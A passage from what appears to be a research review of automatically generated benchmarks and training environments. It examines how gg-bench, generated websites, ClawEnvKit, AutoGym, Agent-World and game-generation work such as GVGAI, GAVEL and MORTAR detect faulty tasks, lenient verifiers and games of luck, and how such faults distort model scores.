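Verma and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two groups that explicit reasoning is critical for success. They may be right, but the prompt required every model to reply with only the number of its move. A reasoning model could still work through a position before replying, while GPT-4o had to choose immediately and couldn't write down that it should aim for 17. The gap therefore partly reflects this restriction, and a fairer comparison would have let all the models write out their steps.

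*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence of how much writing out steps would have helped. The researchers asked models to predict the results of new board games, mostly variants of tic-tac-toe, and compared the predictions with perfect play for the 78 games where they could estimate it. GPT-4's predictions explained 31% of the variation in the correct results when it answered directly and 38% when it wrote out its steps. The figure was 50% for o1 and 82% for GPT-5. Predicting who will win isn't the same as playing, but these results suggest that the ban on written steps accounts for some, but not all, of the gap on gg-bench.

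All seven models are now old, and later work on generated games cites gg-bench but builds its own games. The nearest thing to an update is *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which describes gg-bench as its closest relative. Its games are new variants of poker that a conventional program assembles from adjustable parts, and the models play one another. Llama-3.3-70B came last of twelve models, at 2.56 chips per game below the average. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 above it, though its lead over the next three is too small to be sure of the order. On 27 games small enough to solve exactly, the leading models were competitive against perfect play. Such models would very likely score well above 36% on gg-bench, so its published results are best read as a record of how older models performed.

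### What a beaten agent proves

Ying and colleagues, who cite gg-bench among the proposals for generated tests, warn that fully automatic generation can produce tasks without meaningful structure. gg-bench's main protection against this is the 80% rule, which is meant to detect a skill gradient. The strength of this protection depends on the number of matches.

The paper describes "every pairwise comparison of checkpointed agents across six matches". This could mean that each pair played six matches, or it could refer to the six pairs that four copies can form. If each pair played six matches, a game passed when one copy won only five of them. If each match were a coin toss, a given pair would finish 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time, and at least one of the six pairs would do so 77% of the time, so most games of pure luck would pass. With 30 matches per pair, only about 0.2% of them would.

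Games of pure luck can't be very common in the benchmark, judging by the language models' scores. A model wins about half its matches in a fair game of chance, however badly it plays, but Llama-3.3-70B won only 7.4% overall. Even if it lost every match in the other games, no more than about 15% of the benchmark, or 19 games, could be fair games of chance.

But a game can reward skill and still have very little depth. In Power Match, each player picks a base and an exponent from 1 to 9, and the higher power wins. The best choice is always 9⁹. A copy of the agent that has learned this will beat one that hasn't, so the game passes, although there is nothing more to learn. In Digit Dilemma, players take turns removing a digit from either end of a random line of 20 and appending it to their own number, and the higher number wins. Each player's first digit becomes the leading digit of a ten-digit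 number, so the first two moves decide the winner unless those digits are equal.

Given enough matches, the 80% rule shows that one copy learned something useful that another had not. It doesn't show how much there was to learn, or whether the useful thing was planning, arithmetic or a single fact about exponents. Verma and colleagues make a narrower claim, that their result proves the games are "practically beatable", which is much easier to defend. But the winning copy had practised for up to a million steps, whereas a language model has to play from just the rules and the current position, so an opponent that the practised copy can beat may still be too strong for any newcomer.

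The choice of who moves first is another weak point. The first player can always win Reach 27, and in Power Match the second player wins ties and so never loses with 9⁹. The paper doesn't mention swapping sides, either between the copies or when language models play. If a model always had the worse side in such games, some of its losses would not be informative about its skill. Shadarevian and colleagues reject a game if one side wins more than 65% of the decided deals when both players move at random, and they have each model play every deal from both sides. The random-play check would miss the first player's advantage in Reach 27, because random players split the game almost evenly, but swapping sides would correct for it.

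The small number of draws is weak evidence that the games are well designed, though Verma and colleagues also make that inference. The prompt asked for games without draws, and the timeout filter removed games that went on too long, so few draws were to be expected whatever the quality of the games. Nor is a lack of draws a sign of good design in general, since tossing a coin never ends in a draw and chess between strong players often does. Power Match avoids draws by giving ties to the second player, which makes it less fair. The low number does show that o1 followed the instruction and that stalemates aren't distorting the scores.

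### Scores without a human baseline

No group of people has played gg-bench under the same conditions as the models, and the paper gives no score for a player that moves at random. Without these baselines, o1's 36% win rate is hard to interpret. It would be poor if people who had just read the rules won 80% of their matches, but impressive if they won only 20%, because the opponents would then be hard for any beginner. A random player would be easy to add and would show how much of the weaker models' 7% to 9% win rate requires skill.

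The same gap weakens the paper's explanation of how models lose. Verma and colleagues describe a match of Cross Over played by o1. In this game, each side moves pieces along a track and tries to capture the enemy's pieces or invade enemy territory. o1 moved a piece to where the agent could capture it, left its home area undefended and left one piece unmoved for the whole match. Verma and colleagues attribute these mistakes to an inability to judge long-term consequences. They may be right, but many people might make the same mistakes in their first match, and one match can't show how often o1 makes them.

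People could also say whether they understood the rulebook and whether the game was worth playing, which can't be determined from the win rates of trained agents. Collins and colleagues had about 20 people rate how fair each of 121 new games seemed and about 20 rate how fun each seemed, all before playing. The fairness predictions explained 62% of the variation in the correct results, compared with 89% for a program that searched through possible lines of play. For gg-bench, this suggests using programs to check whether the two sides are balanced and people to test whether a newcomer can follow the rules and improve with practice.

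## Inspecting generated environments for faults

Verma and colleagues checked ten gg-bench games by hand, too few to rule out faults in many of the others. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AutoEnv, inspected far more environments in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*. They had a language model generate 500 websites for shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government. Each site had 15 to 30 pages and a database, and the sites came with 6,842 tasks in total. Before any repair, the average site had 12.4 defects, and a search found a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks.

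### Four kinds of defect

| Kind | Example | How a checker can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The link to the checkout leads to a missing page | Follow every link from the home page |
| Semantic | A price field reads "TBD" | Compare each value with what the field should hold |
| Consistency | A product costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page | Compare every mention of an item with the database |
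| Feasibility | The "Add to cart" button does not respond | Try to carry out the task |

The most common defects were not always the most harmful. Semantic defects were among the most common, but a page with placeholder text usually still works. Feasibility defects were rarer and blocked tasks most often, partly because they are defined as defects that leave no way to complete the task. But they were also the most harmful when Zhang and colleagues put defects back into repaired sites and trained agents on them.

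A single task can have several defects. In one shop, the task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30 and place the order. The site had no route to the cart. The mouse was listed at $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed what the page displayed but not the cart in the database. The verifier checked for an order marked as placed, but no button on the site could mark one. Every agent would have failed the task, even though each page looked plausible by itself.

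### Searching for a way through

To decide whether a task is feasible, the team looked for a bounded executable trace, which is a sequence of allowed actions, no longer than a set limit, that leads from the starting state to a state the verifier accepts. The search first checks whether the verifier accepts the starting state. If not, it tries every action available there, keeps each new state that results and checks those in the same way, until the verifier accepts a state or the limit is reached. For the repaired mouse task, the shortest trace runs from the home page through the search results, product page, cart and checkout to the confirmation.

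A trace proves that some sequence of actions satisfies the verifier, but that sequence may not complete the task. If the verifier accepted any placed order, the search could buy a keyboard and the task would count as feasible. A failed search proves even less, because the solution may be longer than the limit or need text that the search never typed. The number of sequences also grows quickly, since ten possible actions at each of six steps give a million. The paper also describes a checker in which GPT-4 proposes the sequence of actions, so the checker can miss any solution that GPT-4 doesn't propose.

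The same search guided the repairs, so it might have inflated the results. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 720 tasks with a second program that had separate code and searched in a different order, and replayed 240 of them by hand. On the raw sites, the second program found 46.1% of tasks feasible and the replay found 44.8%. On the repaired sites, the figures were 92.9% and 91.7%, slightly below the 94.8% from the original search. Zhang and colleagues did the replays themselves, so outside testers would be more convincing, but the improvement is far too large to be an artefact of one program.

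### Repair and its alternatives

The repair loop begins with ordinary code that checks links, data types and database fields. Four GPT-4 checkers, one for each kind of defect, then look for what the code missed. Each report gives a location, severity and confidence, and leads to a repair if the severity or confidence is high enough. The loop first fixes defects that others depend on, so it repairs the missing cart page before the contents of the cart. Each repair changes only the parts named in the report, and the checkers then re-examine the neighbouring pages and affected tasks. Three rounds cut the defects from 12.4 to 4.2 per site and raised the feasible share to 90.7%, and later rounds added little.

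The team compared this with simpler methods on the same sites.

| Method | Task-blocking defects per site | Feasible tasks | Human success | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 4.9 | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Fixed rules | 4.1 | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One GPT-4 checker | 2.7 | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Five GPT-4 answers and a vote | 2.1 | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
| AutoGen, a general system of cooperating agents | 1.6 | 88.7% | 89.2% | 28 |
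| Full method | 0.7 | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

A hand count of defects on 80 raw sites helps to explain these differences. The fixed rules were right in 96% of their reports but found only 39% of the defects. The single GPT-4 checker found 67%, but more than a fifth of its reports were false, and about one in eleven repairs changed something that wasn't broken. The full method found 87%, and 91.5% of its reports were correct. Its advantage doesn't come only from using more text, since a reduced version that used about as much text as the single checker still made 87.4% of tasks feasible.

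The hand count also came to about 16 defects per site, so 12.4 may be too low, though the hand count included some additional kinds of defect.

### A repair that seemed to make things worse

The fixed rules raised the feasible share by 4.6 percentage points, but human success fell by 9.7 percentage points, from 36.9% to 27.2%. Zhang and colleagues mention that rule-based checks can reduce human success but don't explain why.

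Bad repairs are one possibility. Only 72% of the repairs that followed rule-based reports removed the defect without creating another serious one. A repair could also open a route that only a program can find. For example, if a new link to the checkout is labelled "Page 14", a program that tries everything will click it, but a shopper may never think to.

The drop could also be due to chance. The paper doesn't describe the human testers or give the number of attempts. If each figure came from 100 attempts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The AutoGen row also has people succeeding on 89.2% of tasks, although only 88.7% were feasible. Either the people attempted a different sample of tasks, or they completed some that the search had failed to solve, or the verifier passed work it should have failed. The human column is therefore too uncertain to show that rule-based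 repair does harm, but it does give a reason not to treat the share of feasible tasks as a measure of how usable a site is.

### From training to testing

Zhang and colleagues built these sites to train agents rather than test them. The kinds of defect and the methods for finding them also apply to tests, since a broken checkout can block an agent in either setting. The 48.6% figure applies less well because it describes raw output, and most test makers filter theirs in some way. The 5% to 8% of tasks that were still infeasible after repair are a better guide to how many faulty tasks remain after a careful pipeline, although the rate will vary with the generator and the length of the tasks.

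Faults also affect training and testing differently. An impossible training task wastes practice and misleads the agent, but good tasks can outweigh it. Agents trained on the raw sites still completed 12.4% of tasks on a subset of WebArena, an established set of web tasks, compared with 18.6% for those trained with the full method. In a test, each faulty task counts directly toward the score. Long tasks have more points where a fault can occur, so simply dropping the faulty tasks leaves a test with too many short ones.

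Code handles clicks and navigation on these sites, but a language model proposes each permanent change to the database, such as a new order, while the site is running. Code then checks the proposal. On repaired sites, 2.8% of these updates still broke a rule of the site. Someone training a model might accept these errors in return for variety, but a test designer could avoid them by writing the updates in ordinary code.

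### What faults do to a score

A simple formula shows how faults distort a test result:

observed success = f·p + (1 − f)·g

Here f is the share of sound tasks, p is the model's true success rate on them, and g is its false-pass rate on the rest. Suppose model A solves 90% of sound tasks and model B solves 70%.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks sound | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| 48.6% sound, no false passes | 43.7% | 34.0% |
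| 48.6% sound, false passes 5% for A and 30% for B | 46.3% | 49.4% |
| 94.8% sound, the same false passes | 85.6% | 67.9% |

In the second row, even a perfect model could score only 48.6%, and the gap between A and B shrinks from 20 points to under 10. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes more than six times as many tasks, if the two models' results are independent.

In the third row, the weaker model wins. This happens whenever

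(1 − f)(g_B − g_A) > f(p_A − p_B)

If model A leads model B by 20 points on the sound tasks and 48.6% of tasks are sound, B scores higher overall when its false-pass rate on the faulty tasks is at least 19 points above A's. If 94.8% are sound, no difference in false-pass rates could reverse that lead. But leading models are often only a couple of points apart, and even with 94.8% of tasks sound, a 37-point difference in false-pass rates would erase a 2-point lead.

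Models can easily differ this much in false passes. Suppose an Orchard level puts its only tree out of reach, and the verifier checks only whether the picker ends at the gate. One model uses all its moves looking for a route to the tree and fails. Another takes a few steps, turns back and passes. Over many such levels, the second model would look like the better planner.

An evaluator who has estimated f but not g can still put limits on p, the success rate on sound tasks, because g must lie between 0 and 1. If a model scores 80% on a test where 94.8% of tasks are sound, p is between 78.9% and 84.4%. If only 48.6% were sound, the range would be very wide for most scores. This calculation also can't correct for a link between faults and difficulty. If the longest tasks break most often, the sound ones are easier than the set the designer intended, and p overestimates the model's success on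 that set.

### Checks on form

Some pipelines check each task before it enters the benchmark. *ClawEnvKit*, which generates office and computer tasks, has a validator with three parts, none of which requires an agent to complete the task. The first runs 12 tests of form, such as whether the scoring weights add up to about 1 and whether any rule forbids an action the scoring requires. The second checks that every action, object and constraint in the user's request appears in the task. The third asks a language model once whether the task is solvable, which should catch requests such as fetching tomorrow's emails. A task that fails gets up to three more attempts.

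A task can pass all three parts and still reward very little work. One published example asks the agent to recover a damaged database. It gives 35% of the completion score for mentioning "WAL", "journal" and "recovery", all of which appear in the instructions. The instructions also contain "integrity", one of two words that share another 10%. Recovering from simulated service errors makes up a fifth of the overall score. An agent gets that fifth in full when no errors occur, and none occur in this task because it uses no services. A reply that only repeated the instructions would therefore score 52% without any points from the language model that judges quality.

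*ClawEnvKit* looked for verifier errors in 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls and scored below 40%. In 43 of them, the agent had used a wrong parameter name, so the service rejected the call. The paper counts these as agent mistakes and concludes that the scoring never punished a valid solution. But none of the 12 tests of form compares parameter names with what the service accepts. If a tool description gave the wrong name, a competent agent would fail in the same way. The inspection also left out high-scoring runs, where false passes would be.

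The benchmark's ranking of GPT-5-nano above Claude Opus 4.6 deserves a similar check. GPT-5-nano, a small model, scored 54.9% and Opus scored 52.4%, although Opus completed slightly more of the work. Opus lost more points to the safety rules, which reduce a task's score to zero when an agent breaks one. Opus may have taken more forbidden actions, but some rules only check for forbidden words. In the database task, a report that no password had leaked would score zero because it contains "password".

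### Planning the answer before the task

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) reverses the usual order of generation by writing a blueprint before building the environment. The blueprint sets out the facts that lead to the answer, what the question will leave unsaid and what will count as success. The system then builds an environment to fit the blueprint and adds distractors, such as outdated records. The question and the environment together must contain everything needed for the answer. The system calculates the reference answer from the finished database, so the answer key matches the database even if mistakes were made while filling it.

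In one example, a manager who buys metal parts asks whether his Asia-Pacific vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The blueprint defines this as the share of metal parts deliveries that arrived on time, which was 78 out of 96, or 81.25%, against a target of 90%. The count leaves out 12 deliveries filed under "Precision Metals", a retired label. A careful analyst might include them if the old label covers the same goods, which would put the result between 72% and 83%. The vendors would still miss the target, but the verifier accepts only figures within one point of 81.25%, so the analyst would fail unless exactly 9 or 10 of those 12 deliveries had arrived on time. The blueprint, the answer key and the verifier all leave out the 12 deliveries, so checking the three against one another can't reveal that the omission is debatable.

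The system runs a separate check for other defensible answers. People also inspected every remaining task to see whether the answer was reachable, whether a distractor blocked every route and whether the verifier matched the task. This goes further than anything in ClawEnvKit, but generation alone costs $2 to $4 per task, compared with about eight cents for ClawEnvKit.

Repairs in this project show how easily faults can be mistaken for difficulty. The harder of two sets began with 350 office tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.30 on 57% of them. After three rounds of repair and the removal of 70 tasks, that share fell to 39%, a drop from about 200 tasks to 109. Even if all 70 removed tasks had scored below 0.30, about 20 others no longer did after repair. Noronha and colleagues also reviewed 300 tasks from an earlier generator, Agent World Model, and kept only 217, so their pipeline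 isn't unusual in producing faults.

### Keeping the tasks that an agent can solve

The similarly named *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, keeps a task only if an agent succeeds in at least two of five runs. This tests solvability more directly than asking a model whether the task looks solvable, and it removes nearly all tasks that no agent can pass. The standard for the tools inside the environments is looser. A tool only has to pass more than half of its tests, which are written by the same coding agent that wrote the tool, so a tool that fails four of ten tests is kept.

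Repeated solving can't detect a verifier that is too lenient, and it even favours one. If an agent passes a task with probability q on each run, the task survives with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁵ − 5q(1 − q)⁴

A sound but hard task with q = 0.1 survives the filter only 8% of the time, while a faulty task whose lenient verifier gives the agent a false pass 80% of the time survives more than 99% of the time. Suppose that 60% of new tasks are sound and the agent solves them 30% of the time, 20% are impossible, and 20% have this lenient verifier. The filter removes all the impossible tasks but also more than half of the sound ones. Faulty tasks make up 41% of what is left, compared with 40% before filtering, and all the remaining faults raise scores.

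The filter also makes the test's difficulty depend on the agent used to solve the tasks, because it removes most tasks that agent cannot solve. This is sensible for training, which is the purpose of *Agent-World*, but a test of stronger models needs some of the removed tasks.

Each task had passed a filter in which an agent solved it at least twice in five attempts, yet Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a stronger model, solved most of the finished tasks only once in ten attempts and some not at all. The paper takes these low solve rates as a sign that the tasks are difficult. The pipeline also rewrites tasks to make them harder, which could explain the difference if it happened after the filter. Alternatively, some reference answers may depend on a peculiar reading of the question that the solving agent happened to share with the model that wrote it. Reading a sample of the failed attempts would help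 to decide between these explanations.

### When the generator and the checker agree on a mistake

In *Agent-World*, GPT-OSS-120B writes the tasks, the code and the marking criteria. For some tasks it writes a question, then a program whose output becomes the reference answer, and then a verifier based on both. If it interprets "last month" as the past 30 days instead of the previous calendar month, all three will contain the same error and agree with one another. An agent built on the same model may well make the same error, and its success will count as evidence that the task is sound.

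The website repairs can make such an error worse. When no trace satisfies the verifier, the repair may add the buttons and database entries a trace would need. If the verifier was wrong, the repair will make the wrong result easy to reach, and the feasible share will rise.

Additional checks help only if their errors differ. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faulty tasks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same tasks. Running one model five times and taking a vote, as in the website comparison, removes random errors but not a misreading that the model makes every time. A model from another company may miss different faults, though both models will have learned from much of the same text.

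Li and colleagues describe several projects that test the verifier directly by running reference commands through it, asking experts to review it or measuring how often it agrees with known results. Reference solutions mainly reveal verifiers that reject good work. To find verifiers that accept bad work, an evaluator also needs plausible but wrong solutions, such as an order for the wrong mouse, and should read a sample of passed runs as well as failed ones. The best check for misreadings is probably to have someone read only the instructions, write down what would count as success and then compare that with the verifier.

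## Letting programs of known strength play the game

A task without faults is still useless as a test if strong and weak players get the same score. Checking links, databases and verifiers won't reveal this. The obvious way to find out is to let players of known strength try the task and see whether the stronger ones do better. This method comes from research on software that designs video games, and the 80% rule in gg-bench is one version of it.

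### Games that separate good players from bad ones

Software that invents games produces far more bad ones than good ones, so it needs an automatic way to tell them apart. In *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles* (2015), Nielsen, Barros and colleagues proposed comparing how well different programs play the same game. They expected generally better programs to outperform generally worse ones by a larger margin, on average, in well-designed games.

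They tested this in the General Video Game AI framework, a collection of arcade-style games all written in the same concise description language. The programs don't see the rules but can try out moves in a copy of the game before choosing one. Seven programs played 18 games designed by people, 146 versions of such games with some rules randomly changed, and 65 games with random rules. The table shows how often four of the programs won.

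| Player | Designed games | Altered games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer, built for arcade games | 45% | 31% | 26% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and follows up the promising ones | 25% | 15% | 28% |
| Random moves | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| No moves at all | 6% | 10% | 18% |

Explorer beat the player that does nothing by 39 percentage points in designed games, 21 in altered ones and 7 in random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the result depends on which players are compared. Tree search beat random moves by 19, 4 and 7 points in the same three groups, so by that measure the altered games were no better than the random ones. Explorer's large lead in designed games may also be partly because it was built for them.

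The team left out two designed games in which the programs scored much alike, and this omission favours the hypothesis. But counting both as having no gap would only lower the 39 points to about 35, so the difference between designed and random games is real. However, it is a difference between averages, which is not enough for a test designer, who has to decide about one game at a time.

### Generators that aim for the gap

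The same team then used the gap to breed new games. Nielsen, Barros and colleagues, in *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, started from designed or random games, changed their rules at random and kept the versions with the highest value of

f = (RD(score) + RD(wins) + a + b) / 4

RD, the relative difference, is the gap between the results of a strong search program and a player that does nothing, divided by the larger of the two results. The term a is −1 if a program can win within 50 time steps, and 1 otherwise. The term b is 1 if the game can be both won and lost, and −1 otherwise. Of 54 evolved games, 46 scored above 0.98 out of 1, but the team judged that none was of reasonably high quality.

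Many of the evolved games had lost their core challenge. In some, the player could walk through walls, and in others the enemies did no harm. In a version of Boulder Dash, where the player digs for gems and then heads for an exit, gems stayed in place after the player collected them, so standing on one for a second was enough to open the exit. Even a game this trivial passes the test, because a player that actually plays can win it and one that never moves can't.

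Some of the games depended largely on luck. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of plays, six per program, but the formula makes the problem worse. One win in six against none gives RD(wins) = 1, the same as six wins against none. Suppose every player wins a game 11% of the time, however it plays. In about a quarter of comparisons, the strong program will win at least once and the idle one never, so RD(wins) will be 1. A search through many such games will therefore find many that get the top score for wins by chance.

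Liu, Togelius and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving Game Skill-Depth using General Video Game AI Agents*, used a better opponent. In their game, two spaceships fire missiles at each other. A ship earns 100 points for a hit and loses a set number of points for each missile it fires. Changing this penalty, the speeds and the reloading time gives 14,400 versions. The team looked for versions in which tree search most often beat a program that only spins and shoots.

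In some of the winning versions, firing a missile deducted a lot of points. If it deducts 100, a hit only earns those points back, so the spinning program can never finish above zero and a player that never fires can't lose. In other versions, missiles deducted few points but moved slowly, and the search program coasted out of range, turned to fire a volley as it passed the enemy and flew on, which looks much more like skill. Both kinds of game got high scores, and the team could tell them apart only by watching them.

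In a second experiment, the search program played copies of itself that simulated half or twice as many continuations per move. In the versions selected through matches against the half-budget copy, that copy also beat a random player in 81% to 92% of matches, so these games separated at least three levels of play. However, people could beat both original programs in many versions. The measured gap therefore covers only the lower part of the skill range, and a game could separate two weak programs even if a good human player had nothing left to learn.

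### Several measures in one score

Because a skill gap can be this misleading, one option is to combine it with other measures. In *GAVEL* (2024), Todd, Padula and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite parts of existing board games and scored the results in stages. A game that doesn't compile gets −3, and one that can't be played gets −2. Random players then play 100 matches of each remaining game, which gets −1 if one side's win rate is more than 50 percentage points higher than the other's or if players have a real choice of move in fewer than half of the positions.

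Tree-search players then play ten matches against each other. These matches give five numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how evenly the wins are split, how many matches do not end in a draw, how many finish within the move limit, how often players have a choice, and how much of the board they use. The sixth number, strategic depth, is the share of ten matches that tree search wins against a random player. The final score is the harmonic mean of the six, which is lowered more by one bad result than an ordinary average is. For example, five values of 1 and one of 0.2 give a harmonic mean of 0.6, compared with an ordinary average of 0.87.

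The harmonic mean is much too kind to games of chance, however. Tree search would win about half its matches in a game of pure luck, so strategic depth would be about 0.5. With perfect values on the other measures, the game would score

6 / (5 + 1/0.5) = 0.86

Todd and colleagues count a game as high-scoring if it scores above 0.5. A strategic depth score that starts at 0 when the two players do equally well would avoid this.

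An average run of GAVEL produced about 107 games above that threshold. Experts then looked through high-scoring games and found some interesting ones, including a game in which five pieces in a row win, four in a row lose and surrounded pieces leave the board. They also found rules that never affect play, such as dice that no other rule uses. Todd and colleagues say that good scores on their measures are far from enough to show that a game is interesting.

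### Comparing a whole order of players

Two players give only one comparison, and it can come out right by luck. Nasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MORTAR*, used five players to evaluate small games written by GPT-4o-mini. Three of them run the same tree search with 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 iterations. The fourth moves at random and the fifth does nothing. The expected order is the one just given, and Kendall's tau measures how well the results agree with it:

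τ = (C − D) / (p(p − 1)/2)

Here p is the number of players, C is the number of pairs that finish in the expected order and D is the number that finish in the opposite order. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. In AllyCraft, a game about leading summoned allies into battle, nine of the ten pairs formed by the five players finished in the expected order. In the other pair, the player that does nothing finished above the random one, because careless moves lost points. This gives τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

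Chance alone would rarely produce a τ as high as 0.8. If all 120 possible orders of the five players were equally likely, five of them, or about 4%, would give a τ of 0.8 or more. But 29 of them, or 24%, would give at least 0.4, the value for a game called TreasureHunt. Nasir and colleagues list τ for six games in a comparison with human opinions, and three of the values are 0.3 or 0.5. A single ranking of five players without ties can't produce these values, so either some players tied or the values are averages over several rankings.

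Kendall's tau also gives every swapped pair the same weight. The swap in AllyCraft is harmless, because a benchmark doesn't need to rank random moves against no moves. If the two strongest search players had changed places instead, τ would still be 0.8, but the game might be useless for comparing strong models. τ also ignores the size of the gaps between players. Win rates of 51%, 50%, 49%, 48% and 47% in the expected order would give a τ of 1, though a few more matches could easily change that order.

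In that comparison, ten people judged three pairs of games on how interesting, novel, fun, frustrating and easy to understand they were. The game with the higher τ got the better total in two pairs and the worse total in the third. Picking the better game in each pair at random would be right at least twice half the time, so this result is hardly evidence either way.

People may like games for reasons that have little to do with skill. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which conference visitors compared levels from four generators. Visitors chose levels from a simple generator, which never test-played its levels, 78% of the time. They chose levels from each of the other three, which used playing programs, 35% to 40% of the time. Yet most of the simple generator's levels were either impossible or easy. This is a reason for caution about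 AI GameStore, which relies partly on the idea that popular games tend to reward skill, although visitors who try two levels may judge differently from people who keep a game on their phones for months.

### When the players are the models under test

AutoEnv's last filter uses two language models instead of search programs. Zhang and colleagues dropped 22 of the 87 environments that reached this filter because GPT-4o-mini consistently beat the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. They treat such a result as a sign that rewards are close to random.

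But if rewards were random, the weaker model would rarely lead consistently. If "consistently" means on five levels out of five, GPT-4o-mini would do so in only about 3% of games of pure chance, and the filter would keep the other 97%. A consistent lead for the weaker model shows that something in the environment affects the score. Either a fault lowers the score for good play, as when the code rewards the wrong side, or the stronger model is worse at this task.

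A fair number of the 22 environments were probably dropped because they were faulty. The groups are small, but environments whose themes people had reviewed passed this check more often (87% against 70%), and Zhang and colleagues say the review mainly removed inconsistent rules. Clearer rules shouldn't have made much difference if the dropped environments mostly reflected real weaknesses of DeepSeek-V3.1.

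Real reversals do happen, however. Zhang and colleagues give separate results for six of the final environments. Claude Sonnet 4, which beats DeepSeek-V3.1 overall by 41% to 34%, led in three and trailed in two. In the sixth, a memory game, both scored zero, as did the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. A filter built on Claude and DeepSeek might have removed two environments that the actual filter kept, and neither filter would have removed the memory game.

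Other tests also show that no single ranking of models holds in all settings. In *ProxyWar* (2026), where language models write programs that compete in games, model rankings in games with full information correlated at only 0.28 with rankings in games with hidden information. In *Orak* (2025), a set of video-game tests, Minitron-8B came first when models fought each other in Street Fighter III, but not when each played alone. The exact head-to-head order is uncertain because each pair played only three matches.

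Such a filter can change a benchmark's results substantially. Suppose that one model leads another by 20 points in 60 of 100 environments, ties with it in 20 and trails by 20 points in the other 20. Its average lead is 8 points. After the filter removes the 20 environments where it trails, its lead is 15 points, although neither model has changed. The result would then partly reflect the designers' assumption about which model is stronger. Removing environments where the order reversed only by chance does less harm, because those reversals tend to disappear when the models play again, whereas genuine ones would remain.

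Losing a few good environments in order to remove broken ones is often acceptable for training. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a training set that keeps only tasks where a stronger model beats a weaker one by a clear margin, after removing gaps caused by unstable infrastructure. Such tasks give the learner something to imitate. But users of a test want to know which tasks a strong model fails, and this rule would remove them. Reading the 22 rejected environments would have taken little work and shown which were broken.

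### Players that keep the ranking open

The simplest way to avoid assuming the answer is to test games with players that aren't themselves being evaluated. The three search players in MORTAR differ only in how much they search, so we can expect one to beat another without assuming which language model is better. A game that passes can still rank the language models in any order.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) assumes even less. It requires every level except tutorials to stay unbeaten through a million random steps. Passing this test is good evidence that nobody will finish a level by accident, but it doesn't show how two competent players would compare.

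More search doesn't always mean better play. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe games designed to lure programs away from the best strategy, for instance with rewards that look attractive at first. Programs ranked very differently on these games than in the framework's regular competition. The games reward skill, but a check based on the usual ranking could reject them. As an alternative, Perez-Liebana and colleagues mention choosing games by how much information their results give about the programs playing them. A game that reliably separates two programs is informative whichever wins, unlike a game of luck. But this method would also keep a game whose code rewards the wrong side, so someone still has to investigate surprising results.

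Search programs also need a fast copy of the environment and a fairly short list of possible moves. That suits Orchard, but not a simulated office where an agent writes emails. Even in games, a gap between search programs doesn't guarantee a gap between language models. The framework's version of Boulder Dash got the maximum score for separating a search program from a player that does nothing, but when *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) tested nine language-model agents on it, they all scored 0%.

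For office tasks, an evaluator can instead run one model with more or fewer steps, or with and without a tool it should need. Pass/fail scoring can hide a task's skill gradient, because a player who completes most of the task gets the same zero as one who does nothing. *Occamy-1.0* recommends partial credit for this reason.

### A gap in what?

Even a large and reliable gap between two programs' scores doesn't show which ability produced it. One contest in the General Video Game AI framework included a level very similar to one the learning programs had practised on. A learning program scored 61.5 there, against 41.7 for a program that plans by simulating moves. On the next, less familiar level, the learning program scored −1 and the planning program 48.6. Someone who saw only the first result could have mistaken the learning program's memory of the practice level for greater skill.

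Comparing players that differ in just one respect can narrow down why their scores differ. In the original Orchard level, a program that always goes to the nearest tree scores two, while a search program that looks all 20 moves ahead scores four. If the two programs are otherwise identical, looking ahead explains the difference.

This shows that planning is enough to do well, but not that it is necessary. A program that has learned where the generator usually puts the richest tree may do just as well. An evaluator can add players that use a suspected shortcut and check that they fail. Moving the trees around would make knowing their usual positions useless, but a player that plans would still find the best route.

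## People as players and judges: AI GameStore and AAAWorld

A search program that plays Orchard gets the positions of the trees straight from the code, so it never misreads the map or misunderstands an instruction. People make both mistakes, so they are better at showing whether a newcomer can play the game. They also provide the human baseline that gg-bench lacks. In AI GameStore, people helped to repair the generated games, and other people then set the standard for the models. In AAAWorld, a more recent project, people rated generated games after playing them, and their ratings often differed from the results of an automatic checklist.

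### From app charts to playable games

Ying and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new game from a description of each of the 100 games selected from the app charts. Every new game had to use only the keyboard, keep score, have several levels and allow pausing.

A language model then wrote a test script for each game from the game's own code. The script simulated key presses and checked for bugs, and the model repaired the game until it passed. Like gg-bench's filters, such tests are better at finding crashes than wrong rules.

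A person then played the game, asked for changes in plain language and played again, until the game seemed playable, reasonably engaging and true to the original. Although the games had already passed all their automatic tests, they needed 4.7 rounds of changes on average, and the whole process took about half an hour per game. Some of the requests were probably matters of taste rather than bugs the tests had missed. The players at this stage were co-authors, who knew what each game was supposed to be. This helps them spot departures from the original, but it makes them poor judges of whether the instructions make sense to someone new.

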